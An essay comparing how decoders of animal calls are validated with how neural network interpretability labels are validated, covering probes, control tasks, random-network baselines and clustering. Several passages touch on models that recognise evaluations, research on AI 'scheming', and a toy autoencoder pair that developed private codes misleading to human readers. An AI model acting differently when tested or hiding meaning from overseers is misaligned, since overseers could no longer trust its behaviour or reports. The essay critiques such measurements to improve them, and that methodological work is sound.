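# How decoders of animal signals are validated, and what neural network interpretability can learn from it

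## Decoders, receivers and ground truth in animals and in networks

Animal communication research studies the calls, gestures, scents and other signals that pass between animals, partly to find out what those signals do and what, if anything, they mean. Neural network interpretability studies the numbers an AI model computes between its input and its output, to find out what those numbers stand for. The two fields have little subject matter and almost no literature in common, but both produce labels that can't be checked against a known correct answer. A biologist's software may label a recording from the savanna "leopard alarm", and an AI researcher's tool may label the numbers inside a language model during a task "this model suspects a test". A monkey cannot confirm the first label, and although a researcher can ask the language model about the second, its reply is another output that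 needs interpreting.

Researchers in both fields therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Biologists have been collecting it for much longer and have documented many of their own mistakes.

### Signals, senders and receivers

A *signal* is a call, posture, scent or electrical pulse that one animal produces and another can perceive. The animal that produces it is the *sender*, and an animal that perceives it and may respond is a *receiver*. When a vervet monkey calls after spotting a predator and the rest of the group runs for shelter, the caller is the sender and the others are receivers.

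A *decoder* is any person or procedure that assigns a meaning or category to a signal. A field biologist who hears a call and writes "leopard" in a notebook is a decoder, and so is a program that has learned to sort ten thousand recordings into types. *Ground truth* is knowledge of the right answer from a source other than the decoder being tested. The biologist has ground truth about the leopard if she saw it, but not if she only inferred it from the call.

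Even the biologist who saw the leopard does not have ground truth about what the call *means*. Given what she saw, it could mean "leopard", "large animal on the ground" or "climb", or it could only express fright. Validating a decoder is difficult mostly because knowing the circumstances of a signal is not enough to establish its meaning.

### The same roles inside a network

A language model takes in text as a series of short pieces, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next piece. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each piece. The word "bank" starts out with the same list in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans, but the two lists differ a few layers later.

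An earlier computation writes an activation and a later computation reads it, so the earlier one corresponds to the sender and the later one to the receiver. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the arrangement in transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The components of a transformer exchange information through a shared channel, the residual stream. Slightly simplified, its state at layer $\ell$ for an input $x$ is

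$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0(x)$ is the numerical form of the input text. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ adds by moving information between words, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what it adds by transforming the information at each word separately. Every component adds to the same running total, so a later layer receives the sum of all earlier contributions and may respond to only a small part of it.

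Researchers call a direction or pattern in activations a *feature* when they propose that it stands for one concept. If activations shift in the same way whenever the text concerns rain, that shift is a candidate "rain" feature. Researchers look for such patterns instead of reading individual neurons because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Their definition of a feature is stricter, because it requires that the pattern predict the concept and that changing the pattern also change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

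Interpretability researchers often use two tools to find features. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of Othello-GPT, a network that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe can predict from its activations which squares are occupied, although the network never received a picture of the board. Researchers have to choose a property before they train a probe, but not before they train a *sparse autoencoder*, which is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For the sentence "Paris was wet in April", it might return a lot of feature 4,012, some of feature 977, and nothing else. A person or another model then has to act as a decoder, by looking at which other texts activate feature 977 and deciding to call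 it "rain".

Researchers can also *intervene* on an activation by changing it partway through the computation and observing the effect on the output. They might add the supposed rain feature while the model writes a story about a picnic, and check whether the story then has the guests run indoors. The closest parallel in animal research is the playback experiment, in which biologists play a recorded call to animals when its usual cause is absent.

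### Carrying information, using it and meaning it

A decoder that usually assigns the right label may support any of three claims of different strength. A signal *carries* information about X if knowing the signal improves a guess about X. The receiver *uses* that information if it would behave differently without the information. The signal *means* X if its role between sender and receiver is to stand for X, so that giving the signal when X is absent is a mistake.

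Suppose that large monkeys give deeper leopard calls than small ones. A decoder could then estimate a caller's weight from the pitch, so the call carries information about body size. Listeners do not use that information if they respond in the same way to deep and high-pitched leopard calls. Even if young males do use it, by keeping their distance from deep-voiced callers, the call does not mean "I am large". This is because a small monkey with an unusually deep voice is not raising a false alarm about its weight, as it would be about leopards if it called when none was near.

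Interpretability has a version of this three-way split. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests for networks. Harding divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and a downstream part, which turns $h(s)$ into the output. Harding calls the downstream part the decoder, but it corresponds to the receiver in animal research. On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activation could in principle misrepresent the property. A probe provides evidence about the information condition. To test the use condition, Harding proposes removing the information from the activation, while changing the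 rest as little as possible, and checking whether the downstream part does worse at the task.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", which a language model wrongly classifies as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent a word as a verb when it isn't one.

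*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition from its criteria for diagnosing representation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. The counter-argument starts from the idea of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the standard examples: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is a fire, so this information cannot be false. Other accounts of information are looser.

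The possibility that a call is wrong affects how researchers check a decoder. Suppose nine calls in ten occur with a leopard nearby and the tenth occurs when something rustles in a bush. Either the call means "leopard" and a tenth of the calls are false alarms, or it means "possible danger in the undergrowth" and every call is correct. The counts are the same in both cases, so a researcher cannot choose between these meanings without a view about what would make a call wrong.

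A network can also use text that doesn't mean what it appears to mean. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports this in a toy natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. The data were synthetic, so the true content of each activation was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the pair developed private codes, with the rebuilding model coming to depend on particular wordings even though they were false. The text helped the receiver rebuild the activation but would have misinformed an English speaker who took it at face value.

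The same questions apply to the label "this model suspects a test". In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) discuss an experiment in which researchers showed language models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers called this ability "evaluation awareness". Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts is different from recognising one's own situation. They point out that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

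Their objection concerns answers to questions, but it applies to probes too. A probe that separates test prompts from ordinary ones shows that the activations differ between the two. That is a modest finding, since the text of test prompts often differs recognizably from that of ordinary ones. The probe doesn't show whether any later layer uses the difference, or whether the pattern represents "this is a test" or "this text resembles an exam".

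### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, a horse, is the standard warning about decoders in animal research. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him around Germany for free in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. When asked for the date of the Friday after a Tuesday that fell on the eighth, he tapped eleven times. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, a cavalry officer and the director of the Berlin zoo, correctly concluded that there was no trickery, but Hans could not do arithmetic.

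The psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated what the horse was doing. According to Skeptical Inquirer (2013), most of his experiments compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's description of one version. Von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear, then Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could have known the sum. He got 3 right out of 31.

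Pfungst also varied whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst then watched the questioners. They tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when the horse reached it, and Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed. None of them knew they were doing it. Pfungst then played the horse himself, in a follow-up described in a chapter of his book *Clever Hans*. People stood beside him and concentrated on a number while he tapped with his hand, and he often saw their heads jerk slightly upward at the final tap.

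Unlike in the leopard case, the correct answer here was known. The demonstration was flawed because everyone present could do the sum, and the horse picked up the answer from them. Blind testing worked because it kept the questions the same but stopped the horse from getting the answers from people.

The mistake made with the horse recurred in the 1970s, when Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. According to Summerfield and colleagues, Terrace went back over the video recordings and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim to make the signs that suited the occasion. Nim's most famous "sentence" was sixteen signs of repeated begging for an orange. Terrace also asked whether an ape that signed more or less at random until food arrived would produce the same record, a question his colleagues had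 neglected. The field lost its funding after he published.

Machine learning researchers speak of a Clever Hans effect when, for example, an image classifier gets its answers from a caption printed on the photograph. The Clever Hans case also suggests two precautions for people who label activations, though this is an inference by analogy. First, a researcher who has named a feature "rain" and then judges whether new examples fit the name is, like von Osten, honest but hoping for a particular result, so the judge should not know which texts activated the feature. Second, if all the prompts in a data set that test the model are multiple-choice and the ordinary ones are not, a probe for "suspects a test" can score well by detecting multiple-choice questions. Only prompts that break this link, such as tests in another format, will reveal the problem.

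### Precedents for borrowing from animal research

Several groups have proposed applying methods from animal research to AI. *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) sets out five evaluation principles from the animal literature and applies them to transitive inference, such as concluding that Ann is taller than Cy because Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy. Summerfield and colleagues use the history of ape-language research to criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They ask for control conditions, explicit hypotheses and fewer anecdotes.

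Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, add that a badly designed test can make an animal seem to have an ability it lacks, as with Clever Hans, or hide an ability it has. In one test of whether dogs keep track of hidden objects, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs do poorly, and early studies concluded that they could not track hidden objects. Later work found that the container was distracting them, and other measures suggest that they do have the ability. Voudouris and colleagues see the same pattern in language models that fail at sums with large numbers. The models receive digits in chunks, with "100" as a single symbol, and they do much better when researchers reduce that problem.

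All of this work is mainly about behaviour. Researchers give the system a task, look at its answer and rule out mundane explanations. This offers little direct guidance on how to check a label for something inside the system, though some of the lessons plausibly carry over. A probe that finds nothing may have failed as the container test did, because the researcher looked for the property in a form the network does not use. Research on animal communication is a closer model for the problem of assigning a meaning to a signal that passes between two parties, but these papers draw on it much less than on research on animal intelligence.

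### Whether decoding is the right aim

Biologists disagree about whether they should try to decode animal signals. Press coverage gives some idea of the range of views. In November 2026, *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) put science "on the verge" of decoding animal communication, but warned readers not to be fooled by dogs that press talking buttons. The same month, Euronews' *Can AI help us talk to animals?* (2026) called translation a distant prospect. Aza Raskin is among the optimists. He co-founded the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that applies machine learning to animal communication. According to *Animals are Talking to Each Other. Can AI Help Us Understand Them?* (2026), he and his colleagues envision a world in which birds can vote and dolphins represent themselves in court.

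The programme's advocates made a much more sober scientific case for it in 2023. They use "decoding" to mean working out a signal's function. Machine learning would search large sets of recordings for associations between calls, behaviour and surroundings, and biologists would then test the resulting hypotheses with controlled experiments. They concede that archival recordings are unlikely to be enough, because these usually lack information about who was calling, to whom, and in what circumstances.

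Stephanie King, who co-leads a long-running dolphin project at the University of Bristol, told The Guardian that talk of "cracking" or "decoding" animal language is misleading and pushes scientists towards premature claims (reported in bdnews24.com's *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?*, 2026). For King, the priority is to understand the dolphins' system on its own terms. Luke Rendell, who studies marine mammals at the University of St Andrews, complained of organisations that treat decoding as a matter of "when" and not "if", and said that similar overreach had damaged the field's credibility before.

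The two camps agree more about method than the quotations suggest. King thinks AI can transform research if scientists use it responsibly, and the advocates of decoding want the same fieldwork and experiments as King. The objection to the word "decode" still has some merit, because the word implies that the signals contain a message and that it can be put in human terms. *Animals as Communication Partners*, a review of the ethics of such research, calls language "only one possible form of communication, not its apex". A program built to translate dolphin whistles into English will produce English even if the whistles contain nothing that English can express.

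Interpretability faces the same risk whenever a tool must describe activations in words. Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept doesn't require it to match a category people can name, and they note that most research focuses on concepts people readily understand. Concepts that matter in a model's computation but have no natural human description remain underexplored.

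## Evidence from context: what a call or an activation predicts

Decoding a signal usually starts with finding out what it occurs with. Biologists record calls and note which animal gave each one, what was happening at the time and what the animals did next. They then train a classifier, a program that learns to predict one of these facts from the sound alone, and test it on calls it was not trained on. If it does better than guessing, the calls carry information about that fact.

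The guessing rate is easy to get wrong because it depends on how common each context is. With four equally common contexts it is 25%, but if two thirds of the calls come from one context, a program that always names that context is right two thirds of the time. The choice of test calls also matters, because a classifier that does well on new calls from the same animals on the same days may have learned to recognise the animals, or background noise such as the wind on those days. Biologists can check for this by testing it on animals and days left out of the training data.

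### Quarrelling fruit bats

For *Everyday bat vocalizations contain information about emitter, addressee, context, and behavior*, Prat, Taub and Yovel (2016) recorded and filmed 22 captive Egyptian fruit bats around the clock for 75 days. Nearly all the calls these bats make in the roost come from squabbles between two individuals, and the squabbles sound much alike to humans. Trained students watched the videos and noted who was calling, to whom, in what kind of squabble, and how it ended. They left out any call whose caller was in doubt, the main reason almost 90% of the calls were excluded. The analysis used 14,863 calls from seven females.

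| What the classifier predicted | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the seven females was calling | 71% | 14% |
| Which of four kinds of quarrel it was (food, perch, sleeping place, unwanted mating) | 61% | 25% |
| Which bat the call addressed (calls of one female) | 50% | 33% |
| Whether the two bats then parted or stayed together | 62% | 50% |

These accuracies are averages of the success rate in each category, so one very common category can't inflate them.

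Prat and colleagues tested several other explanations for the classifier's accuracy. If one female did most of the squabbling in the sleeping cluster, a program could identify "sleeping place" from her voice alone, so they classified context separately for each female. Accuracy rose to an average of 75%. Food calls might also sound different because the caller's mouth is full, but accuracy was still 64% when they used only food quarrels in which the caller's mouth was empty. When they gave the classifier only the background sound, it could not reproduce the results.

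The study tested the classifier on each call after training it on all the others, rather than holding out whole days or whole quarrels. The training data could therefore include calls from the same quarrel, made a few seconds earlier. Such calls share a caller, a distance from the microphone and a level of excitement, so some of the accuracy may come from recognising the quarrel.

Even with a better split, differences in the callers' excitement, or *arousal*, can confound the result. If bats are angrier about food than about perches, a classifier that sorts calls by anger will predict context well. Prat and colleagues accept that the differences between calls might reflect only the caller's emotional state, but reply that a listening bat could still use them. They describe the information as what a listener could in principle extract, and say that its natural function is still unknown. The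 study did not test whether bats can tell a food quarrel from a mating quarrel by ear.

### Vervet alarm calls and the missing contexts

Vervet monkeys' alarm calls are the textbook case of animal calls with meanings, largely because of playback experiments in which monkeys that heard the calls took suitable cover. Systematic acoustic analysis of the calls came only with *Vervets revisited* (Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, 2015), which used recordings dating back to 1963. A classifier assigned 98.7% of 235 female calls to the right type of predator: eagles, snakes, or leopards and other ground predators.

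Price and colleagues then added similar-sounding calls that females give during fights within their group or with another group. Accuracy across the five contexts fell to 71.4% of 504 calls. Calls to ground predators remained distinct, with 94.5% classified correctly. The classifier also recognized 81.6% of the eagle calls, but only 31 of the 80 calls it put in the eagle category were responses to eagles. Another 48 came from fights.

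For male barks in South Africa, the classifier separated barks at leopards from barks during fights with 74.9% accuracy. However, 159 of the 243 barks were responses to leopards, so always answering "leopard" would have been 65% accurate. In a test that controlled for the caller's identity, the classification was only marginally better than chance.

Price and colleagues warn that studies comparing only a few contexts probably overestimate how specific calls are. They deliberately made their own comparison hard by choosing fight calls that resembled alarm calls and excluding screams. The 71.4% figure therefore doesn't describe vervet calls in general, but it does show that the 98.7% figure depended on leaving out fight calls.

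They also mention anecdotal reports that vervets under direct attack from an eagle gave "chirps" and "barks", the calls they usually give to leopards. That would make sense if these calls reflect extreme alarm and leopards are the usual cause of it. A classifier trained only on typical encounters could not show whether the calls reflect extreme alarm or the presence of a leopard, because the two would nearly always occur together in its data.

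### Rare events

The eagle calls illustrate a general problem with rare events, which is clearer with invented numbers. Suppose that monkeys give a certain call at 80% of leopard encounters and at 10% of other moments, and that a leopard is present 2% of the time. In 1,000 moments there are 20 with a leopard, which produce 16 calls, and 980 without one, which produce 98. The probability that a call indicates a leopard is

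$$P(\text{leopard}\mid\text{call})=\frac{0.80\times 0.02}{0.80\times 0.02+0.10\times 0.98}=\frac{0.016}{0.114}\approx 14\%$$

The call can still help the monkeys, because it raises the probability of a leopard sevenfold. A monkey that climbs a tree at every call makes about six unnecessary climbs for each leopard it avoids, which may be worthwhile. But a biologist who recorded every call as a leopard would be wrong six times out of seven.

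The same arithmetic applies to features in a network. Suppose a feature labelled "request to forge a prescription" is active on 95% of such requests and 1% of all other prompts, and that one prompt in 10,000 is such a request. In a million prompts, the feature would be active on 95 of the 100 forgery requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 other prompts, so fewer than 1% of its activations would be correct. On a test set of 100 forgery requests and 100 other prompts, 95 of its 96 activations would be correct.

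Test sets with equal halves are common in interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) scored each feature's description on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 that did not. Such a score can help compare descriptions, but it does not measure how often a text that fits the description will activate the feature in ordinary use.

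### Bonobo calls and 336 circumstances

Human observers usually decide in advance which contexts to record, and they may choose badly. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* (Salis, Martin and Girard-Buttoz, 2025), a review of research on crows and their relatives, lists as one difficulty that most rook calls were not tied to a particular context in observational studies. Either rooks use most calls flexibly, or the observers did not record the contexts that mattered to the rooks.

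One remedy is to record almost every circumstance around a signal. Salis and colleagues describe a proposal to define a signal's meaning as the set of circumstances that occur with it more often than chance. Berthet and colleagues applied this approach to wild bonobos in a 2025 paper in *Science*. They noted the presence or absence of 336 circumstances for 735 observations of calls from 30 animals. The observations covered seven types of single call and 19 types of combination, defined as two calls within two seconds of each other. They then used a statistical method called multiple correspondence analysis to map the observations, so that calls given in similar circumstances lay close together.

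Berthet and colleagues used distances on this map to argue that bonobo calls are compositional, which means that the meaning of a combination depends on the meanings of its parts. They also argued that in some combinations one call modifies the other. They glossed the high hoot as "pay attention to me" and the low hoot as "I am excited", but the two together as "pay attention to me, I am in distress".

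In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) ran the relevant part of this analysis on 10,000 data sets with every circumstance replaced by a coin toss. At the usual threshold, a sound test should give a significant result in about 5% of them, but this analysis gave at least one in 34.5%. When they kept the gaps in the original data and randomised only the recorded values, the rate rose to 84.3%. The pattern of gaps could therefore produce results that looked like evidence of meaning. That could happen if, say, observers rarely had a clear view of the audience when bonobos gave a certain call.

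One problem is that the analysis treated distances on the map as independent. The 26 call types give 325 distances, but each type contributes to 25 of them, so one badly placed type distorts all 25. Some types had little data, with as few as five observations for one combination. Wartel and colleagues proposed a different test, which shuffles the call labels, redraws the whole map each time and compares the overall separation between call types. About 26% of the shuffled data sets had at least as much separation as the real one ($p = 0.26$).

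The coin-toss simulations are strong evidence against the original test. The shuffling result is harder to interpret because it covers all 26 types and all 336 circumstances at once. If only a dozen circumstances matter to bonobos, the other 324 may hide their effect. The result also covers any difference in context between call types, including single calls, so it doesn't address compositionality specifically. Bonobo calls may well combine in the way Berthet and colleagues proposed, but this data set doesn't establish that they do.

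### Checking a decoder against location

A decoder's accuracy score is only as reliable as its labels. In *Spatial validation of acoustic individual identification models without ground truths*, Best, Dassow and colleagues (2026) set out to recognise individual male cao-vit gibbons, a critically endangered ape, by their songs. Software grouped the notes by similarity, an expert assigned the groups to males, and the researchers trained a neural network on the resulting labels. The network reached an average precision of 0.98 on a test set, but the test labels came from the same procedure, so the score mostly showed that the network could reproduce the procedure's labels.

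They checked the names independently by locating the singers, since a gibbon can only be in one place at a time. Sound reaches distant recorders at slightly different times, which reveals where the singer was. Males sing within their own territories, so Best and colleagues assumed that calls from within 100 metres of each other on the same day should have the same name, and that calls from far apart should have different ones. Averaging how well the names met these two expectations gave an estimated accuracy of 0.77, against 0.45 for random names. In simulations with known answers, such estimates were typically off by about 0.05 as long as the true accuracy was above 0.7.

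The two scores measure somewhat different things, so the drop from 0.98 to 0.77 is only approximate. Best and colleagues also point out that each territory may have its own background noise, such as a stream. A network that recognised the stream would name the right gibbon without recognising its call, and checking against location could not reveal this, because the stream and the gibbon are in the same place. Best and colleagues think the effect is small here, partly because the males' ranges overlap.

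A similar check on whale calls was less reassuring. Blue and fin whales both make short calls of falling pitch, and researchers have often labeled these by context, assigning each call to the species whose distinctive song occurred within half an hour. *Searching for separation between frequency-modulated calls of blue and fin whales* (Wöhle, Parcerisas and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 231 calls from recorders attached to whales of known species. The fin whale calls were almost all shorter than 0.6 seconds and the blue whale calls longer than 0.7. Applied to recordings from the Southern Ocean, this duration rule agreed with only about 45% of the labels from context. The tagged whales lived off California and Chile, so the rule may fail in the Southern Ocean, but at least one of the two methods must be wrong about a large share of the calls.

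Networks have no location, but researchers know other constraints on them without needing a decoder. In most current language models, the activation at a word can depend only on that word and the words before it. If a probe seems to read the topic of a question from activations that come before the question, it must be picking up something else, perhaps the format of the prompt. The reasoning is the same as with a gibbon that appears to sing from two hills at once, though none of these studies uses the constraint in this way.

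### Probes and control tasks

A probe is the network counterpart of the bat classifier, with activations in place of sounds. It raises an extra worry, because a powerful probe can learn a task by itself from any activations that identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as tag 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these. The random tags have no grammar in them, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as the difference:

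$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0. A larger probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe could have got its score largely by memorising. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers, because the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

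*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations contain the word's identity, so the score reflects how easy that is to read out as well as how much the probe can memorise. The paper reports a probe that scored as the least selective, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

The bat study could apply the same idea by giving each recording day a random "context" and measuring how well the classifier learns it. A high score would mean that differences in sound between days were enough to produce good results. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for position in a text. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run, and early positions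 work more often than late ones. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position, so that position can't give the probes an advantage over the control. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat it.

Other recent work uses stricter splits. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps whole types of scenario out of training, the equivalent of holding out whole individuals or days in animal studies. It also trains a classifier on fragments of the text to see how much can be predicted without the network's activations. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for the strongest possible text-only classifier.

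Probes for whether a model suspects it is being tested show why the text-only comparison matters. Researchers often build these probes by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) kept the task text identical and varied only the wording around it, with six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use. Across four models, the probe's score rose with model size under one choice of wording (a correlation of +0.94) and fell under another (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

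The scoring items were also flawed because the "test" items were synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the others were real user requests. Noël found that a direction built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. This is a criticism of the measurement, and models may still represent being tested.

### Features in random networks

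The labels of sparse autoencoder features, which often come from a language model, need a different control, a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the real and the random versions, had a language model describe the features, and measured how well the descriptions predicted where each feature was active.

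In many settings, random and trained networks had similar scores, especially in the larger models. The procedure was able to produce low scores, because they fell to near chance when each word received a new random code at every appearance. An ordinary random network still turns the same word into much the same numbers each time, so a feature that is active on "Tuesday" can appear without any learning, and "the word Tuesday" is a correct description of it.

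Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few words, while those in trained networks became less word-specific in later layers. They argue that the average description score misses this difference, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the sparse autoencoder and left the language model intact. In their most successful version, each feature direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point, which in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions still leaves room to learn a good deal. Descriptions of this version's features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and it did about as well at picking out concepts and editing the model's answers. When the directions were fixed at random, the autoencoder did clearly worse at rebuilding activations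 and editing answers, though it matched the trained one on some tests of picking out concepts.

The newest results are mixed. In a model trained on single-cell data, *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) found that 39% to 40% of random directions passed a standard test for biological enrichment, compared with 9% to 13% of the features from a trained sparse autoencoder. Without the random baseline, the autoencoder's result might have looked like a modest success. By contrast, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 concepts in individual dimensions of activations, and the same search on three untrained language models found 0, 0 and 11 of them, so a method can pass the random-network test.

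Shuffling labels often gives too weak a baseline. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve equations from physics, whose activations vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept across points destroys its smoothness, so every concept the paper examined easily beat its shuffled version. The paper instead compares trained networks with untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations. The bat study tested significance by shuffling labels between individual calls, which would also break up any runs of similar calls from one quarrel. Shuffling labels between whole quarrels would be a harder test.

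Passing a random-network test shows that a pattern comes from training, but not that any later layer uses it. Heap and colleagues' random networks are useless at predicting the next word, so the information in their features serves no purpose, however accurately a description captures it.

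## Whether the receiver shares the decoder's categories

The bat and vervet classifiers were trained on calls that people had already labelled. Most species' calls have no such labels, so biologists often use software to suggest categories. The software measures each call, places similar calls near one another and divides them into groups, a procedure called *clustering*. Biologists then use the groups as a provisional list of call types.

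The result depends on what counts as similar. Suppose calls A and B have the same pitch but different lengths, while A and C have the same length but different pitches. A program that gives most weight to pitch will group A with B, and one that gives most weight to length will group A with C. In its simplest form, the distance between two calls $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(a_k-b_k)^2}$$

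where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are measurements such as pitch or length and $w_k$ is the weight of each. Anyone who treats the resulting groups as the animals' own categories is assuming that the animals use roughly the same weights. That can fail even between two groups of people. In Mandarin, the syllable "ma" means "mother" or "horse" depending on its tone, but an English speaker would put both in the same category.

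Using a neural network doesn't remove the assumption. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the network's training data and structure still determine which sounds end up close together, as *Bird song comparison using deep learning trained from avian perceptual judgments* (Zandberg, Morfi and colleagues, 2024) points out.

### A test on toddlers

In *The challenge of decoding animal communication using AI* (*Current Biology*, September 2026), Mor Taub, Yossi Yovel and colleagues tried clustering on sounds that people partly understand, made by toddlers who could not yet speak properly. The toddlers were in distress, calling a parent or asking for food, according to the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026). The researchers compared a conventional acoustic method with two neural networks, one trained on animal sounds and the other on adult speech.

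Both networks did better than the conventional method, but their groups did not consistently match the three situations. Some groups mixed sounds with different messages, and some sounds with the same message ended up in different groups. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study uses babies to find why AI fails to truly understand* reports that people who listened to a toddler's successive sounds heard the urgency rise, but none of the models put the sounds in that order.

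The urgency result is the more informative of the two because it compares the models with listeners. A toddler may well make the same whine for food as for a parent, and an adult may work out which one the child wants by looking at the clock. No method could then recover the situation from the sound alone, and the mismatch would not indicate a flaw in the models. But the sound did carry information about urgency, since people could hear it.

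The paper is short and its sample is small. The researchers tested no animal calls, and Hayadan stresses that the paper does not rule out AI ever decoding animal communication. The result also applies only to grouping sounds by similarity. A classifier trained on labelled toddler sounds, as the bat classifier was trained on labelled squabbles, might do better.

### Between 2 and 33 types of goose call

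Greylag geese are a good species for checking clusters against human categories, because biologists have described their calls since 1910. *Investigating the structure of the greylag goose vocal repertoire* (Gies, Lesigang and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 6,500 calls from a flock in Austria. People had sorted these calls into six types, partly by what the geese were doing. Geese give "distance" calls when they cannot see their partner, for example, and "recruitment" calls before take-off.

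Gies and colleagues described the calls in four ways, including a set of 23 acoustic measurements, spectrograms (pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time) and the internal representation of a neural network trained to reproduce spectrograms. They then ran three clustering algorithms on samples of different sizes. The number of clusters ranged from 2 to 33, with a median of 3.

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human labels and chance gives about 0, clusters based on the 23 measurements averaged 0.50. The best combination, which used those measurements, one particular algorithm and the whole data set, reached 0.85. That is a good result, but a biologist studying an unfamiliar species would have no labels to show which combination to choose.

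Choosing the most compact and well-separated clusters would not help much either. On a common measure of these properties, clusters based on the neural network's code had the highest average score, 0.72, but there were usually about three of them, and they merged types that people keep apart. Clusters based on the 23 measurements matched the human labels best but scored 0.66. Gies and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the average number of clusters, 5.3, is close to the six human types, but this is weak support because the results ranged from 2 to 33.

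Some of the call types defined by people do sound alike. When Gies and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels, it identified 37% of alarm calls correctly and labelled 50% as departure calls. But they analysed single syllables, equalised the loudness and left out the rhythm. A goose hears whole calls, with their loudness and rhythm, and can also see what the caller is doing. Geese may distinguish alarm from departure calls without difficulty, or they may treat both as "we're leaving". The study compared software with people and did not test whether geese tell the two apart.

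### Similarity as zebra finches judge it

Zandberg and colleagues tested how the listeners themselves judge similarity between sounds. They trained 23 zebra finches, small Australian songbirds, on an automatic feeder in their aviary. Each bird learned that one set of song syllables meant seeds at the left perch and another set meant seeds at the right. The researchers then mixed in new syllables and rewarded the bird whichever perch it chose, so its choice indicated which set the new syllable resembled more.

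The birds made 22,048 such judgements of 753 syllables. Three programs that biologists commonly use to compare songs predicted the choices better than chance, but not accurately. A neural network trained partly on the birds' choices did best, 2.9 percentage points ahead of an existing program that the researchers had tuned to the same choices. No method could have come near 100%, because the birds were inconsistent. Even the more reliable birds were right only about 74% of the time on the syllables they had trained with.

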